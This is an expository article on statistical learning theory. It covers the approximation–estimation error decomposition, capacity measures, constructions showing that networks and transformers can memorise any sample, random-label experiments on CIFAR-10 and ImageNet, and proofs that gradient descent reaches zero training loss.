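# Fitting the training data exactly: expressive hypothesis classes and estimation error

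## Risk, training error and the parts of a model's error

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives examples, each an input paired with a label, and returns a function that predicts the labels of new inputs. Statistical learning theory studies mathematically when such predictions will be good. Much of it concerns the set of functions that the algorithm can return. A larger set makes it easier to find a function that agrees with the examples, so agreement is weaker evidence that the function will predict well on new inputs. If the set is large enough, some function in it matches every example, whatever the examples are and even if their labels are wrong. Modern neural networks often match their training data perfectly and still predict well. The classical theory cannot explain this combination, according to *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026).

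### A learning problem with noisy labels

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an example that can be worked out by hand. The input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The label y is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, whatever the input. This is unrealistic, because the input carries no information about the label. A learning algorithm receives a training sample of n independent pairs (x, y) and returns a function f that outputs +1 or −1 at every point of the interval.

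A loss function scores a single prediction. Here the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one; for real-valued labels the usual choice is the squared difference. The risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a new example. If f outputs −1 on a fraction q of the interval, then

R(f) = 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The best choice is q = 0, the function that always outputs +1. Its risk, 0.1, is the Bayes risk R⋆, the lowest risk that any function can reach. It is positive because a tenth of the labels are −1 and x cannot be used to predict which ones.

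Computing R(f) requires the data distribution, which the algorithm does not have. It can compute the empirical risk Rₙ(f), also known as the training error, which is the average loss of f on the n training examples. The difference R(f) − Rₙ(f) is the generalisation gap. Usage varies here: "generalization error" means the gap in Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, and the risk itself in Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021), in *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*

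The hypothesis class F is the set of functions the algorithm picks from. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks a function in F with the lowest empirical risk. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, noise included, so that Rₙ(f) = 0. A model that does this is called an interpolator. Since losses are never negative, every interpolator in F is also an empirical risk minimiser.

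The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest training example. At a training point, that example is the point itself, so the rule interpolates. About a tenth of the training labels are −1, and the rule outputs −1 on a short stretch of the interval around each of them. On average these stretches cover a tenth of the interval, so q is about 0.1 and the risk is about 0.18. More data makes the stretches shorter and more numerous, but their total share stays the same, and so does the risk. Because the training error is zero, the generalisation gap is also 0.18. The excess risk (risk minus Bayes risk) is 0.08.

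Benign interpolation means that a model fits noisy data exactly and its excess risk still goes to zero as the sample grows. The nearest-neighbour rule fits the sample exactly, but its excess risk does not go to zero on noisy data. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf recount, Stone proved in 1977 that the risk of a majority vote among the k nearest examples converges to the Bayes risk for every distribution if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero. But this vote does not fit the sample exactly, because it overrides isolated −1 labels.

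The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size that allows an exact fit to the training sample. In one simulation, Dar and colleagues fit linear models with p parameters to 32 examples, and the threshold is at p = 32. Above the threshold, infinitely many parameter vectors fit the sample exactly, and Dar and colleagues choose the model with the shortest one, called the minimum-norm interpolator. For a single example with features (1, 1) and label 2, any weights a and b with a + b = 2 give an exact fit. The weights (2, 0) have length 2, while the weights (1, 1) have the minimum length, about 1.41.

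### Approximation error and estimation error

Write g for the model that the algorithm returns and h for a function in F with the lowest risk in the class. Adding and subtracting R(h) splits the excess risk:

R(g) − R⋆ = [R(h) − R⋆] + [R(g) − R(h)].

The difference R(h) − R⋆ is the approximation error. It depends on the class and the distribution, and more data does not change it. The difference R(g) − R(h) is the estimation error, which arises because g is chosen using a finite sample, without access to the risk itself. Suppose F contained only the two constant functions, "always +1" and "always −1". The approximation error would be zero, since "always +1" is the Bayes predictor, and ERM would have zero estimation error if more than half of the sample labels were +1. If F contained only "always −1", the approximation error would be 0.8 and the estimation error zero.

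Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, Dziugaite and colleagues, and Sterkenburg and colleagues call R(h) the approximation error, without subtracting the Bayes risk. Under this convention, a class that contains the Bayes predictor still has an approximation error of 0.1 in the example. The estimation error is the same under both conventions.

If training stops short of a minimiser, the model's error has a further part, the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, define it as the expected difference in risk between the model that training returns and the exact minimiser, assuming for simplicity that there is only one. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, measure it on the training sample, as the empirical risk of the returned model minus the lowest empirical risk in the class.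 This second definition suits interpolation better, because an interpolator has reached the minimum and so has zero optimisation error, however many other interpolators exist.

### Bounding the estimation error

The standard way to control the estimation error of ERM goes through the generalisation gap. Let D be the largest value of |R(f) − Rₙ(f)| over all f in F. Then:

R(g) − R(h) = [R(g) − Rₙ(g)] + [Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(h)] + [Rₙ(h) − R(h)]

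Rₙ(g) − Rₙ(h) ≤ 0, because g minimises the empirical risk over F and h belongs to F

R(g) − R(h) ≤ D + 0 + D = 2D

So the estimation error of ERM is at most twice the largest difference between risk and empirical risk over the class. The bracket with h is usually small because h is chosen independently of the sample, which makes Rₙ(h) an ordinary average that settles near R(h). But g is chosen using the sample, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the expected empirical risk of a function chosen this way need not equal its risk. The maximum over the class bounds the difference for g, whichever function g turns out to be.

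A class has uniform convergence when D is small with high probability for large enough samples, whatever the distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a single fixed function has a gap above ε by 2·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3 per cent. For a finite class, adding up the bounds for all the functions bounds the probability that any of them has a gap above ε, so the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions. For a class of a million functions, about 3,800 examples are enough to keep every gap below 0.05 with probability 0.99.

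The class of all functions on the interval is at the other extreme. It contains a function that matches the sample at the n training points and outputs −1 everywhere else, with empirical risk 0 and risk 0.9. Hence D is 0.9, and the inequality bounds the estimation error by 1.8. This bound is vacuous because an error rate is at most 1. The nearest-neighbour rule also picks from this class, but its estimation error is 0.08.

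### Measuring the size of a class

Infinite classes need a measure of size other than the number of functions they contain. For functions with two possible outputs, a class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can produce every possible labelling of the set. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, thresholds on a line are functions that output +1 to the left of some point and −1 to the right. They shatter any single input, but no threshold labels the left of two inputs −1 and the right one +1, so the VC dimension is 1. The VC dimension is 2 for intervals and 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane. In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this is not always true. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class of sine-based classifiers with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

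For binary classification, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension d is finite, and D is then, with high probability, at most of order √(d/n). A matching negative result holds when d is large compared with n. If F shatters some set of 2n inputs, then for any algorithm trained on n examples there is a distribution on which some function in F has zero risk, but the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, returns a model with risk at least 1/8. This is because the labels of the inputs in the training set give no information about the labels of the other inputs. This worst-case result shows that a bad distribution exists for each algorithm, but not how common such distributions are.

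Rademacher complexity measures something similar on the inputs that actually occur. Each training input xᵢ is given a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The function in F that best matches these signs is the one with the largest value of (1/n)Σσᵢf(xᵢ). The Rademacher complexity of F is the average of this largest value over signs and samples. It is about 0.08 for the two constant functions and 100 examples. It is 1 for the class of all functions, because for any sequence of signs, some function in the class matches it exactly.

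A proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* replaces the risk of f with its average loss on an imaginary second sample, so that D becomes a comparison between two samples of the same kind. Swapping the i-th example of one sample with the i-th example of the other leaves the probabilities unchanged but reverses the sign of one term in the comparison, so each sign can be chosen by a coin flip. It follows that the largest amount by which risk exceeds empirical risk over the class is, on average, at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

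### The classical trade-off, and what remains of it for a rich class

Enlarging F can only lower the approximation error, but it loosens the bounds on the estimation error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf draw the usual conclusion that total risk is lowest for a class of moderate complexity, because smaller classes underfit and larger ones overfit. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that theorems support the control of estimation error, whereas keeping approximation error low depends on informal judgement about the problem at hand.

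Bias and variance are closely related to approximation and estimation error, but they are not the same. For squared loss, the expected risk is the sum of squared bias (how far the average prediction over all possible training samples lies from the best prediction), variance (how much predictions fluctuate from sample to sample) and irreducible noise. Brown and Ali (2024) show in *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation* that the two pairs of terms differ, although von Luxburg and Schölkopf treat them as near-synonyms. For example, a linear model with 20 parameters, fitted to 10 examples with independent standard Gaussian features, has zero approximation error if the true function is linear in those features. The minimum-norm interpolator still has nonzero bias, because on average it recovers only half of the true parameter vector.

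Now let F be rich enough to approximate the Bayes predictor closely. The approximation error is then almost zero, as *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) notes, and

R(g) − R⋆ ≈ R(g) − R(h).

Almost all the excess risk is estimation error, so whether an exact fit does harm depends on how large the fitted model's estimation error is. The size of the class does not determine this. The nearest-neighbour rule and the growing majority vote both pick from the functions on the interval, but the nearest-neighbour rule's estimation error stays at 0.08 while the majority vote's goes to zero.

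Richness in this sense is different from the ability to interpolate. In the simulation by Dar and colleagues, the inputs have 128 dimensions, and the class is guaranteed to contain the true function only when the number of parameters, p, reaches 128. With 32 to 127 parameters, a model can fit its 32 training examples exactly while its class still has a positive approximation error.

### Realisability and exact fit

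The phrase "the model can fit the data" covers claims that differ a good deal in strength:

- Realisability: some function in F has zero risk.
- Exact fit to the sample at hand: for this particular sample, some function in F has zero empirical risk.
- Exact fit to every sample: for any n distinct inputs and any labels on them, some function in F has zero empirical risk, usually a different function for each sample.

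A class is expressive enough to interpolate n points if, for any n distinct inputs and any labels, it contains a function that fits them exactly. The inputs must be distinct because no function can give one input two labels. For binary labels, this means the class shatters every set of n inputs. This is a stronger condition than having VC dimension at least n, which requires only one shattered set of that size.

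Realisability is an assumption about both the data distribution and the hypothesis class. It fails for every class in the example, because the Bayes risk is 0.1. When it holds, some hypothesis in the class fits the training sample exactly with probability 1, but the class need not be able to fit every possible sample. For example, if a true threshold generates the labels, some threshold always fits them, though thresholds cannot fit every labelling of even two points.

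An exact fit to the sample can also be luck. With five training examples, the class of two constant functions fits perfectly whenever all five labels agree, which happens with probability 0.59. With 100 examples, the probability is below 1 in 30,000. The class of all functions fits every time, so its fit doesn't show how noisy the labels are.

The literature sometimes merges these claims. Bottou and Bousquet use "the realizable case" for zero loss on all training examples. The distinction matters little in their setting, where the class has d parameters and the sample size n is much larger than d. They show that the risk after an exact fit is at most of order (d/n)·log(n/d), which shrinks as n grows, so a class of fixed size can keep fitting exactly only if the labels are nearly free of noise. This reasoning fails when there are as many parameters as examples. A linear classifier with 32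 parameters can fit 32 labels chosen by coin flips, provided the 32 feature vectors are linearly independent.

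## Why large classes contain a function that fits any sample

Fitting a sample of n examples exactly means satisfying n equations, one for each example. A function with n adjustable coefficients can often satisfy all of them, whatever the labels are. The oldest case is fitting a polynomial to n distinct numbers x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. For each i, the product of (x − xⱼ)/(xᵢ − xⱼ) over all j other than i equals 1 at xᵢ and 0 at every other input. Multiplying each product by yᵢ and adding the results gives a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 that passes through every point. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and the labels 1, 0, 1, this polynomial is (x − 2)².

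A polynomial is a linear function of the features 1, x, x², and so on, so fitting one is a special case of linear regression. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the feature vectors of the examples, and let y be the vector of their labels. An exact fit is a weight vector w with Xw = y. If the rows are linearly independent, a solution exists for every y. This requires at least n features, but n features are not always enough. With the feature vectors (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second prediction is always twice the first, so no weights fit the labels 1 and 1. Polynomial features up to degree n − 1 avoid this problem, because n distinct inputs give n independent rows.

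Kernel methods remove the need to choose the number of features in advance. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ).

This fits the sample if Kα = y, where K is the n by n matrix of similarities between training inputs. A kernel is strictly positive definite if αᵀKα > 0 for every nonzero α whenever the inputs are distinct. Then Kα is zero only when α is zero, so K is invertible and α = K⁻¹y fits any labels. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) has this property. For the three points above, it gives weights of about 1.34, −0.98 and 1.34. For two inputs only 0.01 apart with labels 1 and 0, the weights are about 5,000 and −5,000, because the two rows of K are almost the same.

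Computing such a fit is routine. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, solved the system for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The matrix used 30 gigabytes of memory, and solving the system took less than three minutes on one workstation.

### A two-layer network, step by step

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max(z, 0), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs minus a threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one layer of n such units can fit any n distinct inputs in d dimensions with any real labels. Its output is

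f(x) = w₁·max(⟨a, x⟩ − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ·max(⟨a, x⟩ − bₙ, 0).

All units share the vector a, which has d entries. Each unit has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, so there are 2n + d weights in total. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose a so that the projections tᵢ = ⟨a, xᵢ⟩ are all different. Two distinct inputs have the same projection only if a is perpendicular to their difference, and almost every direction avoids this for all pairs at once. Number the examples so that t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ.
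2. Place one threshold before each projected input, so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ.
3. Solve for the output weights. The i-th input lies above only the first i thresholds, so only the first i units are active there. The first equation therefore contains only w₁, the second only w₁ and w₂, and so on. Each equation determines one new weight.

For projected inputs 1, 2, 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and labels 1, 0, 1, the equations are:

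0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2

1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6

2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10

The weights grow because each new unit has to cancel the slope left by the earlier ones and bring the function to the next label within a distance of 0.5. If the inputs continue with 4 and 5 and the labels keep alternating, the next weights are −14 and 18. The function also overshoots between the training points, reaching 2 at 1.5 and −2 at 2.5, although all the labels are 0 or 1.

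The size of the weights depends heavily on where the thresholds are. Thresholds of 0.9, 1.9 and 2.9 require weights of 10, −110 and 1,010 to fit the same labels. With thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, the system is still triangular, and the weights are only 1, −2 and 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest bounding the weights through the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the smallest distance between an input and its threshold. This eigenvalue is 0.5 in the worked example. If the matrix were symmetric, that would limit the length of the weight vector to 2.8, but it is not symmetric, and the actual length is 11.8.

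CIFAR-10, a common image dataset, has 50,000 training images. Cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, each image has 2,352 dimensions. So 102,352 weights, a modest number by current standards, are enough to fit any labelling if no two images are identical.

### Fewer parameters than examples

Some results seem to need far fewer than n parameters because they count units instead. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and size of the weights in memorization*, cite Baum's 1988 proof that about n/d threshold units can fit n binary labels if the inputs are in general position. They add that four times as many ReLUs can fit arbitrary real labels. But each unit has d incoming weights, so the number of parameters is still of order n. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, fit most datasets of n points using three layers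 and about √n hidden units, but two layers of √n units have n connections between them.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of parameters itself to about √n, up to logarithmic factors. They assume that the inputs have bounded length, that any two are at least a distance δ apart, and that the labels come from a finite set. Their network is 12 units wide and about √n layers deep, and it works like a lookup table:

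1. The first layers project the inputs to a line and stretch it until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart. Every point then has a different integer part.
2. The next layers divide the sorted points into about √n blocks of about √n points. For each block, the weights store two long integers. One is a string of the binary integer parts of all the points in the block, and the other is a string of their labels.
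3. The last layers go through the two strings piece by piece. When a stored integer part matches the input, the network outputs the label in the same position.

Suppose a block contains points with integer parts 5, 9 and 12 and labels 1, 0 and 1. With four binary digits per integer part, the first string is 0101 1001 1100, which is the integer 1,436. The second string is 101, which is the integer 5. For an input of 9.3, the network extracts 5, finds no match, extracts 9, finds a match and outputs the second label, 0.

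The saving comes from reusing the decoding layers for every block. With m blocks, the network needs about m stored numbers and n/m decoding steps, and the sum m + n/m is smallest at m = √n. For a million examples, that means about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 points, ignoring constants and logarithms.

This construction needs very precise parameters, since each stored label string in the example is 1,000 bits long. Any network with fixed wiring and W parameters of B bits each has at most 2^(WB) settings, while n binary labels have 2ⁿ possible patterns. Fitting every pattern therefore requires WB ≥ n, so a network with √n parameters needs about √n bits for each one. With 32-bit parameters, fitting every pattern of a million binary labels requires at least 31,250 parameters.

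More precision does not reduce the parameter count below order √n. The VC dimension of ReLU networks with W parameters is at most of order W², so they cannot shatter any set of n points unless W is at least of order √n. Vardi and colleagues cite Sontag's 1997 proof that fitting every set of n distinct points takes a number of parameters proportional to n, so they assume the points are at least a distance δ apart. Under that assumption, fitting every permitted set takes hardly more parameters than shattering a single one.

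Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extended the construction to networks of adjustable shape. If δ shrinks no faster than a power of n, a network whose width times depth is of order √n is enough, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The parameter count is roughly width squared times depth, so for a given product, narrow, deep networks use the fewest parameters. For a million examples and a product of 1,000, a network of width 10 and depth 100 has about 10,000 parameters, while one of width 100 and depth 10 has about 100,000. They also collected results showing that about n parameters are needed if δ is exponentially small in n or if the labels can be arbitrary real numbers.

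Similar results hold for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, show that about √n parameters are enough to store one label, such as the next token, for each of n input sequences, almost regardless of their length. A single self-attention layer, the part that combines information from different tokens, is enough, and it only has to take an average. If each of the T tokens in every sequence has its own label, about √(nT) parameters are enough. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this number is optimal, up to logarithms, for a simplified form of attention, and leave the standard form open. These networks again use weights with very many bits. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), however, shows that for some sets of n sequences, transformers need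 about n parameters, and that letting them write out intermediate steps does not help. Counting bits also gives order n when each parameter has a fixed number of bits.

### One parameter, infinite capacity

The same trick works with only one parameter. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, scales the labels to lie between 0 and 1 and writes each one with τ binary digits. Joining these digits end to end gives the binary expansion of a single number α between 0 and 1. Multiplying α by 2^(kτ) and dropping the whole-number part removes the first k labels, so the result equals the next label to within 2^(−τ). For 1,000 labels at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 bits, or 2,400 decimal digits.

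The one-parameter sine classifiers mentioned earlier have infinite VC dimension for a related reason. They output 1 where sin(θx) is positive and 0 elsewhere. A lemma in a homework problem from the University of Washington (2026) implies that, with θ = 2^m·π, the output at a number x between 0 and 1 is 1 minus the m-th binary digit of x, as long as a 1 appears at that digit or later. Take the inputs 0.0011 and 0.0101 in binary (3/16 and 5/16). Pairing their digits by position gives (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so setting m to 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn produces all four labellings. With longer strings of digits, the same method shatters a set of any size.

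But a class with infinite VC dimension can still fail to fit some samples. The sine classifiers can shatter arbitrarily large sets of well-chosen points, yet no θ gives the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels 1, 1, 0 and 1. The first two labels require θ to lie between 0 and π/2, up to multiples of 2π. The third then requires θ to be at least π/3, which makes sin(4θ) negative, so the fourth input gets the label 0. The class therefore does not meet the definition of a class expressive enough to interpolate.

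Many parameters do not guarantee high capacity either. Models with billions of parameters can have a small VC dimension, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. For example, a threshold classifier whose cut-off is the sum of a billion parameters still has VC dimension 1.

### When an exact fit is impossible

*Global Minima of DNNs* (Mücke and Steinwart, 2019) notes that for the usual losses, if any function is allowed, the lowest possible empirical risk is positive exactly when the same input appears with different labels. If an input appears once with label 0 and once with label 1, the best prediction under squared loss is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on each copy. A model may also be unable to distinguish different inputs. The transformers that Kajitsuka and Sato study receive no information about word order, so the sequences A B C and B A C, which end in the same token,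 must have the same label for the model to fit both.

Limits on the weights can also prevent a network from fitting a sample. A function that takes the values 0 and 1 at two inputs a distance δ apart must have a slope of at least 1/δ somewhere between them. If the bounds on a network's weights keep its slope below 100, it cannot fit such labels at inputs less than 0.01 apart. Projecting the inputs to a line can make fitting harder by bringing them closer together. Vardi and colleagues use a lemma that guarantees, for n points in d dimensions, a direction in which every distance between points keeps at least a fraction √(8/(πd))/n² of its length. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, this fraction is about 0.00000016. Larger weights can compensate for the shorter distances, but Bubeck and colleagues show that the weights in the standard constructions are far larger than necessary.

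Finite precision limits how much information a network can hold, but a large network can usually hold far more than the training labels contain. The labels of 50,000 images in ten classes contain at most about 166,000 bits. An image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 1,649,402 parameters, or about 53 million bits at 32 bits each. The network therefore has enough bits to store the labels, but this does not prove that any setting of its parameters fits them exactly.

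### Approximating a function and fitting a sample

Universal approximation theorems guarantee that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance ε, some neural network of a given type comes within ε of the function. They are often cited as the reason that neural networks can fit anything, but they do not by themselves guarantee an exact fit. For example, polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, but their values at rational inputs are rational, so none equals √2 at 0.5.

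The reverse implication also fails. Functions that are zero except at finitely many points can fit any finite sample, but their average distance from the constant function 1 is always 1. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolation, Approximation and Controllability of Deep Neural Networks*, prove that neither property implies the other for a general class of models that treat depth as continuous time. They also find that any nonlinearity is enough for exact interpolation in the members of this class that resemble residual networks, a common deep architecture. Since these models never send two inputs to the same output, the result requires distinct target outputs.

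A class that can uniformly approximate every continuous function fits every sample exactly if it also contains every sum and every multiple of its functions, as networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width do. The vectors of values (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) that such a class can produce form a linear subspace of n-dimensional space. Because of the approximation property, this subspace comes arbitrarily close to every point, and only the whole space does that. Binary classification doesn't require sums and multiples. Approximation with a small error at every point is enough, because a function within 0.5 of the labels +1 and −1 has the correct sign on every example.

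### Whether training finds the fit

For the linear and kernel models, solving a system of equations finds the exact fit. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes all the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. This can fail even when an exact fit exists. In the worked example, if the thresholds start at 4, 5 and 6 instead of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, every unit outputs 0 at all three training inputs. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights, although the weights 2, −6 and 10 with the original thresholds would fit the data exactly.

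Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find solutions with far fewer than n parameters. Measurements suggest that trained transformers normally store much less per parameter than the √n construction does. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for random token sequences, whereas the construction needs around 1,000 for a million binary labels. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds that trained models' capacity depends mainly on their number of parameters. Since gradient descent may miss the best solution, these measurements give only a lower bound on what the architecture can hold.

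The result also depends on how long training lasts. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, cite earlier experiments in which models stored 1 bit per parameter after seeing each fact 100 times and 2 bits after 1,000 times. In their own experiments, they trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 passes over the data and an extensive search for good training settings. The smallest width that reached perfect accuracy grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The number of parameters did not necessarily grow this slowly, because the models also had a table with one vector for each entity and relation, which grew with the number of facts.

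## Whether trained models fit their data exactly in practice

The best-known evidence that training often finds an exact fit comes from networks trained on random labels. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images a label drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained standard image classifiers on them with the same settings as for the true labels. They used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

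Two of the networks were small versions of Inception, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in an image. One of them used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The other three were a small AlexNet, an older convolutional design, and two fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units. The networks had 24 to 35 parameters per training image. Without explicit regularisation, their accuracies in per cent were:

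| Network | Parameters per image | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 33 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 33 | 100.0 / 82.00 | 100.0 / 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 28 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 35 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 24 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

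All five networks fit the true labels perfectly, and three of them also fit every random label. AlexNet missed 90 of the 50,000 random labels, and the network with one hidden layer missed 330. The networks trained on random labels had a test accuracy of about 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes.

The networks also reached zero training error when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order or replaced them with Gaussian noise. Training started to make progress sooner on these images than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fit every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels grew.

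Regularisers are changes to training intended to reduce overfitting. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, data augmentation randomly alters the images, for example by cropping them, and dropout switches off random units. With random cropping and weight decay, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, while its training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks could still fit random labels perfectly, but AlexNet could not.

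The fit was less complete on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. On the true labels, a larger Inception network reached 99.53 per cent training accuracy without regularisers and 92.18 per cent with all three regularisers, misclassifying about 100,000 images in the latter case. On random labels, it reached 95.20 per cent without regularisers and 91.18 per cent with dropout and weight decay. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for random labels, and thought that doing so would probably make the fit perfect.

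These figures count correct labels, but training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the model gives the correct label probability p. This loss is zero only if p = 1, which a standard classifier with finite weights never quite reaches. Training can therefore bring the error rate to exactly zero, but the cross-entropy only close to zero.

### What the random-label results establish

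Each random labelling was one draw from 10^50,000 possibilities. If training could fit only one labelling in a thousand, it would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the one Zhang and colleagues drew. Its success is therefore strong evidence that training can fit a substantial share of all labellings of these images. It does not show that training can fit every labelling, as the definition of a class expressive enough to interpolate requires.

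Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a training algorithm may reach only part of the hypothesis class, so its effective capacity may be smaller than the class's. The random-label results show that for these networks, even the part that training can reach is large enough to fit mostly arbitrary labels. But the function that training reaches depends on the labels, and with the true labels Inception reached one that classifies most new images correctly. So the experiments do not show that training on true labels would ever produce one of the poor interpolators in the class.

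### Why gradient descent can reach zero training loss

The training loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent could get stuck at a point where the gradient is zero but the fit is poor. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give two informal reasons why this seems to be rare in large networks. First, most such points are probably saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, and the randomness of small batches helps training escape them. Second, when parameters far outnumber examples, the minima may form large connected regions, which are easier to find than isolated points.

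For very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a proof. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, study a network of m ReLUs with output weights of 1/√m or −1/√m. They keep the output weights fixed and train the incoming weights with squared loss, first in the limit of infinitely small steps. Let u be the vector of the network's predictions on the n training inputs and y the vector of labels. Then

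du/dt = H(y − u),

where H is an n by n matrix. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of inputs i and j, multiplied by the fraction of units that are active on both. It measures how much correcting the error on example j changes the prediction for example i. If all eigenvalues of H stay above some positive number, the training loss shrinks exponentially towards zero. In the earlier example where every unit started out inactive, the corresponding matrix is zero, so the predictions never change.

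If m is large and the initial weights are random Gaussian numbers, H starts close to a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the diagonal entries are 1/2 and the off-diagonal entries are cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π). At 60 degrees, the off-diagonal entries are 1/6, and the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is 1/3. At 0.01 radians, λ₀ is only about 0.0016, because the two inputs activate almost the same units and changes to those units' weights affect both predictions almost equally.

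The rest of the proof shows that H hardly changes during training:

1. In a wide network, small changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output, so each unit's weights can stay close to their initial values.
2. Few units then switch between active and inactive on any training input. Since H depends only on the inputs and on which units are active, it stays close to its initial value.
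3. The smallest eigenvalue of H therefore stays above λ₀/2, and the squared distance between u and y shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t).

This guarantees that the squared distance shrinks by a factor of a million by time t = 41 for the two inputs 60 degrees apart, and by about t = 8,500 for the inputs 0.01 radians apart.

The theorem requires that no two inputs are parallel, that the labels are bounded, and that m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the allowed failure probability. Du and colleagues extend the result to steps of finite size. For 50,000 examples, n⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸, whereas the fully connected network that fit CIFAR-10 had one hidden layer of 512 units.

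Later theorems require much less width. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), Oymak and Soltanolkotabi showed that it is enough for the number of parameters to exceed the square of the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that means more than 2.5 billion parameters. Ji and Telgarsky reduced the width to a power of log n for the logistic loss, but they used a property of two-layer ReLU networks that deep networks lack.

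*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the argument to deep networks, but again only for unrealistically large widths. Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, calculated that earlier theorems for deep networks required at least n⁸ parameters for n training examples, or about 4 × 10³⁷ for 50,000 examples. In their experiments, an 18-layer network with 11.2 million parameters reached 100 per cent training accuracy on several image datasets and on random pixels with random labels. They also proved that a number of parameters proportional to n, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough. But their theorem allows a separate learning rate for each parameter, possibly zero, so it does not guarantee that ordinary training with a single rate succeeds.

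Proofs that training makes very wide networks fit their data exactly also show that the weights stay close to their initial values. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives both results for shallow networks. A network whose weights move so little behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, whereas practical networks usually change their features substantially during training.

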